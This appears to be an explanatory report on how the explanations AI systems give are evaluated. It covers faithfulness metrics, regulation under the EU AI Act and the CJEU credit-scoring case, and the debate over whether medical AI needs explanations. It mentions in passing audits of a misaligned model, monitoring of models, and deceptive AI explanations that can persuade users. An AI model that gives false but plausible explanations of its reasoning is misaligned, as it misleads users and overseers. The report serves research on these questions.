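Seth and Sankarapu warn that researchers can influence a score without training anything. In a removal test, researchers choose what to replace deleted words with and what order to delete them in. Both choices can change which method scores best, so a researcher could try several settings and report the most flattering result. Seth and Sankarapu want standard benchmarks partly to prevent this, but they also want metrics to suit particular fields such as health care and finance. The two aims are compatible if each field fixes its tests and settings in advance. Each field would then have its own set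 of tests, as Schuff and colleagues would prefer, rather than one score for all explanations.

### What laws and technical standards require

A regulator could force a choice of metric by requiring a minimum score on one, but neither the main European rules on explanations nor the best-known technical guidance sets a measurable threshold.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, and the reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the outputs. The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. The principles that reasons should be understandable and correct correspond roughly to utility and faithfulness, but NIST didn't set a minimum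 score for either, and following the principles is voluntary.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes methods for making AI systems explainable and the aims that different groups may have for explainability. It offers guidance on choosing a method but does not define a test with a pass mark.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions that affect them, and of the main elements of those decisions, but it doesn't define "clear" or "meaningful". The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.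 The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

The date from which people can use this right is uncertain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. But according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending regulation took effect on 27 July and delayed key obligations. The Slovenian regulator AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for rules on the group of high-risk systems that Article 86 refers to.

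The original proposal to postpone the rules, quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), covered three sections of Chapter III of the Act. It did not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so on that wording the right has formally applied since August 2026. But the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system, so people may be unable to rely on Article 86 until December 2027.

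The preamble to the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Companies therefore can't yet consult a finished set of European standards to learn how to comply. Those standards cover much more than explanations, so the delay isn't evidence that explanation metrics in particular held up the law.

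The most specific requirement comes from a court case that began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling in case C-203/22. Under EU data protection law, Dun & Bradstreet Austria must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. If the company wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

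The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, so a plausible account of why lenders generally refuse people wouldn't be enough. The explanation must also have utility for the customer, who needs to understand it, and a printout of the model's weights wouldn't help with that.

The Court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. A regulator could check such a statement with a test similar to one researchers already use. If a company states that an extra €200 of monthly income would have led to approval, the regulator can enter the higher income and run the system again. But the press release gives no figure for how many such statements a company must get right, or how accurate each one must be.

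## Does the low attention mean the problem is solved, too hard or neglected?

No law or standard sets a pass mark for explanations, so the people who evaluate language models mostly decide for themselves whether to test explanations. Most don't, and we can't tell why from the counts alone. The medical review that found so few studies of explainability found none of security, but that isn't proof that medical chatbots are secure. Matsuoka and colleagues warn that a lack of tests doesn't show that the models perform badly either.

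There are at least five possible reasons for the low counts, and each predicts something different.

| Possible reason | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| The methods are mature | An agreed metric, results that other teams can repeat, and a falling supply of new methods |
| Explanations are too hard to test | People who try to test them and can't, and tests that contradict one another |
| Accuracy is cheaper to test and sells better | Customers who care more about accuracy, and usable tests that few developers run |
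| The work continues under other names | Plenty of research on related topics that answers the same question |
| Explanations are unnecessary | Evaluators who skip explanations but test performance thoroughly |

Several of these could be true at once. A hospital might skip evaluating a model's explanations because they are hard to test and because its doctors never asked for them.

### Are the methods mature?

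Hardly anyone argues outright that explanation methods need little further testing. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) come closest in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They point out that people often use an explanation only as an aid. If a program highlights a suspicious patch on an X-ray, a radiologist can check whether she missed something without knowing the program's full reasoning. Mumuni and Mumuni conclude that highlights "can satisfy most practical needs" if they are precise enough. But they add that popular methods often miss relevant parts of an image or highlight the background, and that the field still lacks reliable metrics and benchmarks.

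The field mostly lacks the signs of a solved problem. Researchers have proposed more than 400 metrics without agreeing on one. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, states that the standardized data needed to track explainability, fairness and privacy over time doesn't exist. Results also often don't repeat. For example, one test usually identified the faithful explanation on one model but usually missed it on another.

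The supply of new methods isn't falling. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of conference papers, the share of explainability papers that mainly proposed a new method rose from 75% to 80% at two conferences from one year to the next, and stayed at about 75% at the third. Stanford HAI counted 393 papers on transparency and explainability at six AI conferences in 2023, 355 in 2024 and 405 in 2025. This suggests the problem is unsolved, but it is weaker evidence than the lack of a metric, because new kinds of AI model need new methods even if the old methods worked well on older models.

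The best evidence for maturity comes from people who use explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 of them. Most said explanations had helped them, and only one said they hadn't helped at all, which would be surprising if the methods were worthless. But more than half of the respondents wanted explanations to increase trust, and more than half wanted to find bugs, and an explanation can help with either without being faithful.

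The survey also included nine people who used only models simple enough for a person to understand directly. Seven said that using such models had helped them significantly, and two said moderately. None of the nine had used a quantitative metric to check their explanations, and they had little need for one, because the logic of such a model serves as the explanation. For these models, a lack of faithfulness tests may well mean that the problem is solved. But Moshkovitz and colleagues note that nobody knows how to build a large language model that is interpretable in this way.

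### Methods before goals

A general lack of interest can't explain why medical evaluators rarely test explanations, because explanation researchers keep developing new ways to generate them. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field worked in the wrong order, developing methods before it had settled what an explanation should achieve or how to tell whether one succeeds.

They want researchers to settle what they are explaining and to whom, which properties the explanation needs, how to test for those properties, and what the reader will do with the result. One of their examples is a highlight on a mammogram that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist has already found. The highlight could pass a test of whether it marks the right place, but the radiologist learns nothing from it about the diagnosis or what to do next. A researcher who started from her needs would have designed a different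 explanation, or at least a different test.

Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would alter a decision, are a partial exception because their goal is clear enough for a researcher to check whether they meet it. But an explanation can meet that goal without being useful. For example, a perfectly faithful explanation could be that a loan applicant would have been approved if they were ten years younger.

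The survey of users shows some of the resulting confusion. Its 34 respondents reported using 40 different methods, 16 of them just for highlights, and eight said they hadn't known which method to choose. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which one in three papers supported its explanations only with anecdotes, such as a few examples that looked right.

They don't call for a halt to new methods, and they exempt research on models' inner workings that aims mainly at scientific understanding. They also answer three objections to putting foundations first.

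Some researchers might think it is too early for a theory. AI models change quickly and many existing methods are misleading, so it could be better to discard those methods and try others than to build a theory around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that the foundations they have in mind are goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, and needn't include theorems about existing methods.

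It may also be faster to keep experimenting, because a rough method can help a practitioner now, while a theory could take years. They reply that clear principles would keep researchers out of dead ends and could lead to larger advances than many small adjustments. That forecast may be right, but a practitioner with a faulty model today has good reason to prefer the rough method.

A harder objection is that explanation researchers might reach sound foundations by trial and error, since engineers found neural networks that worked long before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that the engineers had a clear signal of progress. Everyone could see that a new image-recognition network was better if it made fewer mistakes on ImageNet, a shared set of labelled photographs. Explanation research lacks such a signal, so they expect more trial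 and error to add to the confusion. They list finding an equivalent of ImageNet for explanations as an open problem.

This reply is convincing for faithfulness, where a new method can score best on one metric and fail another, but it is too sweeping for explanations that people use for a measurable task. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders steered models' behavior less well than simpler methods did, a clear but discouraging signal. More encouragingly, Anthropic's activity-to-text tool helped AI agents in audits find what was wrong with a misaligned model. Neither result shows that an explanation is faithful, but both suggest that researchers can tell whether they are making progress if they choose a task first, which is largely what Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend.

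### Too hard to test, or too little reward?

Matsuoka and colleagues attribute the scarce and variable results for explainability, robustness and verifiability to immature evaluation methods and a lack of standard metrics. Mumuni and Mumuni similarly say that evaluating the faithfulness of explanations of language models is extremely challenging.

There is good evidence that people try to assess explanations and get stuck. Many of the surveyed users hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and in 2025 even Anthropic had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness. It is harder to show that this difficulty is why evaluators avoid testing explanations. A doctor who measured only a chatbot's accuracy may have considered testing its explanations and given up, or may never have thought of it, and we can't tell which from a count of published studies.

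Difficulty alone also doesn't explain why fairness gets more attention than explainability. Stanford HAI ranks fairness and bias among the hardest qualities to measure, partly because a metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. Yet the medical review, whose categories were loose, counted far more studies of fairness than of explainability, so difficulty evidently doesn't stop researchers from publishing measurements.

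The commercial explanation is that developers test what customers notice. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders about AI risks in 2025, leaving out China. Their answers fit this explanation only in part:

| Risk | Considered it relevant | Were actively reducing it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Explainability | 36% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 30% | 22% |

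Companies were twice as likely to worry about inaccuracy as about explainability, and three times as likely to be doing something about it. Their interest in explainability had also fallen, from 40% in 2024. But slightly more companies worried about explainability than about fairness, so customer demand doesn't explain why evaluators test fairness more often. A simpler explanation is that developers can run a model through a ready-made set of questions about social groups and get a fairness score.

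Developers don't always report results on tests that already exist. Stanford HAI checked which results the developers of seven leading models had reported. Nearly all reported the standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. For nine tests of safety and responsibility, most results were missing, and only one model, Claude Opus 4.5, had results on more than two. None of these nine tests evaluates explanations. If developers leave out scores they could get with little effort, they might leave out explanation scores too, even if researchers agreed on a metric.

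The quickest tests of a chain of thought take a fraction of a second, and a company that trains language models could easily afford thousands of them, so cost matters less than it first appears. But nobody can be sure what the scores mean, and more convincing tests take more work. Difficulty and neglect therefore reinforce each other. Evaluators don't run quick tests that they have reason to distrust, and few people have an incentive to do the extra work for better ones.

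Researchers' incentives may add to the problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask the reviewers who select conference papers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution in its own right, not just as support for a new method, which suggests that reviewers often don't. A researcher who shows that popular metrics fail may therefore get less credit than one who invents a new metric.

### Work under other names

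Some of the missing attention has moved to topics with different labels. Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the study of explanations of language models into two branches. One explains individual predictions, and the other, mechanistic interpretability, examines how a model works inside. The second branch is growing. In the conference survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, its share of explainability papers rose as follows:

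| Conference | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (2023 and 2024) | 18% | 23% |
| ICML (2023 and 2024) | 8% | 17% |
| ICLR (2024 and 2025) | 20% | 30% |

A keyword count can miss such work. The sample keywords that Matsuoka and colleagues list for explainability don't include "faithfulness" or "interpretability", so their count could have missed a medical study that properly tested whether the reasons a model gave were its real ones.

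AI companies also do work that outsiders can't count. Stanford HAI cautions that the gaps in its table don't necessarily mean that developers ignore safety and responsibility, because they run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a comparable form. OpenAI's long chapter on monitorability and Anthropic's use of activity-to-text tools in its monitors show that at least two companies put real effort into finding out what their models are doing.

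But researchers who use the new names are often studying a different question. A patient usually couldn't use a monitorability test or a score for a sparse autoencoder's features to find out whether the reason a chatbot gave for his diagnosis was the real one. This reading therefore accounts for much of the missing work on chains of thought and models' internal parts, but little of the missing work on the explanations chatbots give users.

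### The case that explanations are unnecessary

Another argument is that evaluators are right not to measure explanations. The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version for medicine, several years before chatbots became common. He begins by noting that doctors often don't know why a treatment works. They have prescribed lithium and acetaminophen for decades without fully knowing how either drug works, because experience and trials show that patients benefit. The cardiologist Eric Topol has also compared AI to such drugs, and *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls the comparison a powerful argument against rejecting opaque AI altogether.

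London also distrusts explanations more than he distrusts opacity. Medical theories often turn out to be wrong, so he considers careful trials a better guide than a plausible causal explanation. *Designing for Complementarity* (2024) quotes him as writing that when people rank explanations above such testing, "patients suffer, resources are wasted, and progress is delayed". If an opaque model detects 92 of every 100 cases of heart disease and an explainable one detects 85, a hospital that chooses the explainable model misses seven more cases in every 100.

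*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* calls this position the "Validation View", as opposed to the "Explanation View". *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications that argue about whether medical AI must be explainable, and found no consensus and no trend over time. London was the figurehead for one side. Luciano Floridi, who wanted to add explainability to the four established principles of medical ethics, was the figurehead for the other.

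Blackman and Veerapen mostly side with London. They point out that informed consent has never required a patient to understand how a treatment works, only its likely benefits and harms, and that doctors already treat illnesses whose causes nobody knows. They also give a mathematical argument. Let A be all the algorithms that could do a task and E the ones that are explainable. Since E is part of A,

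best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

so a rule that permits only explainable algorithms can't improve the best possible result and may worsen it. The inequality is correct, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, and the gap could be zero. Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models are necessarily more accurate in practice. Mumuni and Mumuni report a mixed example from image recognition. An ordinary network classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A model that bases its decisions on concepts people can understand scored 72.2% when built on a similar network, and 79.3% when built on a stronger one. The explainable version beat the ordinary one only when it had better parts.

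The inequality also matters less for chatbots, because asking a chatbot to explain a diagnosis it has already given can't make that diagnosis less accurate.

Critics question London's comparison of AI with drugs. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, call explainable AI the main tool against loss of control, which they think clinical trials alone can't prevent. A later version of the paper instead compares AI with radiography machines, which only trained specialists may operate because they can fail in ways that somebody has to recognize.

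Another criticism is that a drug tested in one hospital will usually work in the next, while an AI model may not. Critics cite a model that detected an eye disease better than experts during development, then couldn't grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this calls for better data and more open development. The example supports them, since the staff didn't need an explanation to notice that the model couldn't grade the images. Blackman and Veerapen add that a doctor can check whether a patient resembles the people in a model's training data. That is reasonable for a specialised tool but hard to do with a commercial chatbot. Stanford HAI reports that AI companies became less open in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about training data.

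A model for pneumonia patients is a better example for the critics. It learned that asthma made severe pneumonia less likely, because doctors had given patients with asthma intensive care and many had recovered. Its predictions could match the hospital's records perfectly and still be dangerous if doctors used them to decide who should go home. London replies that the model was right about how patients fared under normal care, and that data on their treatment would have solved the problem. But somebody had to notice the rule about asthma before anyone could know which data were missing. A trial might also have revealed the mistake, but it would have harmed some of the patients in it.

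Accuracy can't settle every question either. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that explanations are a matter of fairness when AI helps decide who gets scarce medical care. A patient refused a place in intensive care may want to challenge the reasons, and she can't learn them from the model's accuracy rate. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a human decision-maker who considers the model's advice can still give reasons and hear an appeal. This works if the person really makes the decision, but much less well if they nearly always follow the model.

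According to *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), Boge and Mosig think London underestimates explanations, and they want medical AI to give testable explanations linked to hypotheses about causes. That would require more testing of explanations.

London's argument doesn't seem to be why medical researchers leave explanations out. An evaluator who followed him would test performance thoroughly instead, but most of the studies that left out explanations also left out much of that validation. Few studies in the medical review measured even robustness, and Matsuoka and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too incomplete to support claims that these models are ready for high-stakes clinical use.

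London's argument is also about whether to require explanations, but chatbots give them even when nobody requires them. A drug doesn't come with a fluent but possibly false account of how it cured a particular patient. *Designing for Complementarity* cites experiments in which explanations with low fidelity to the model could damage users' trust, and the studies of deceptive explanations suggest that false ones can also persuade people. So a hospital that accepted London's argument would still have to test its chatbot's explanations or turn them off.
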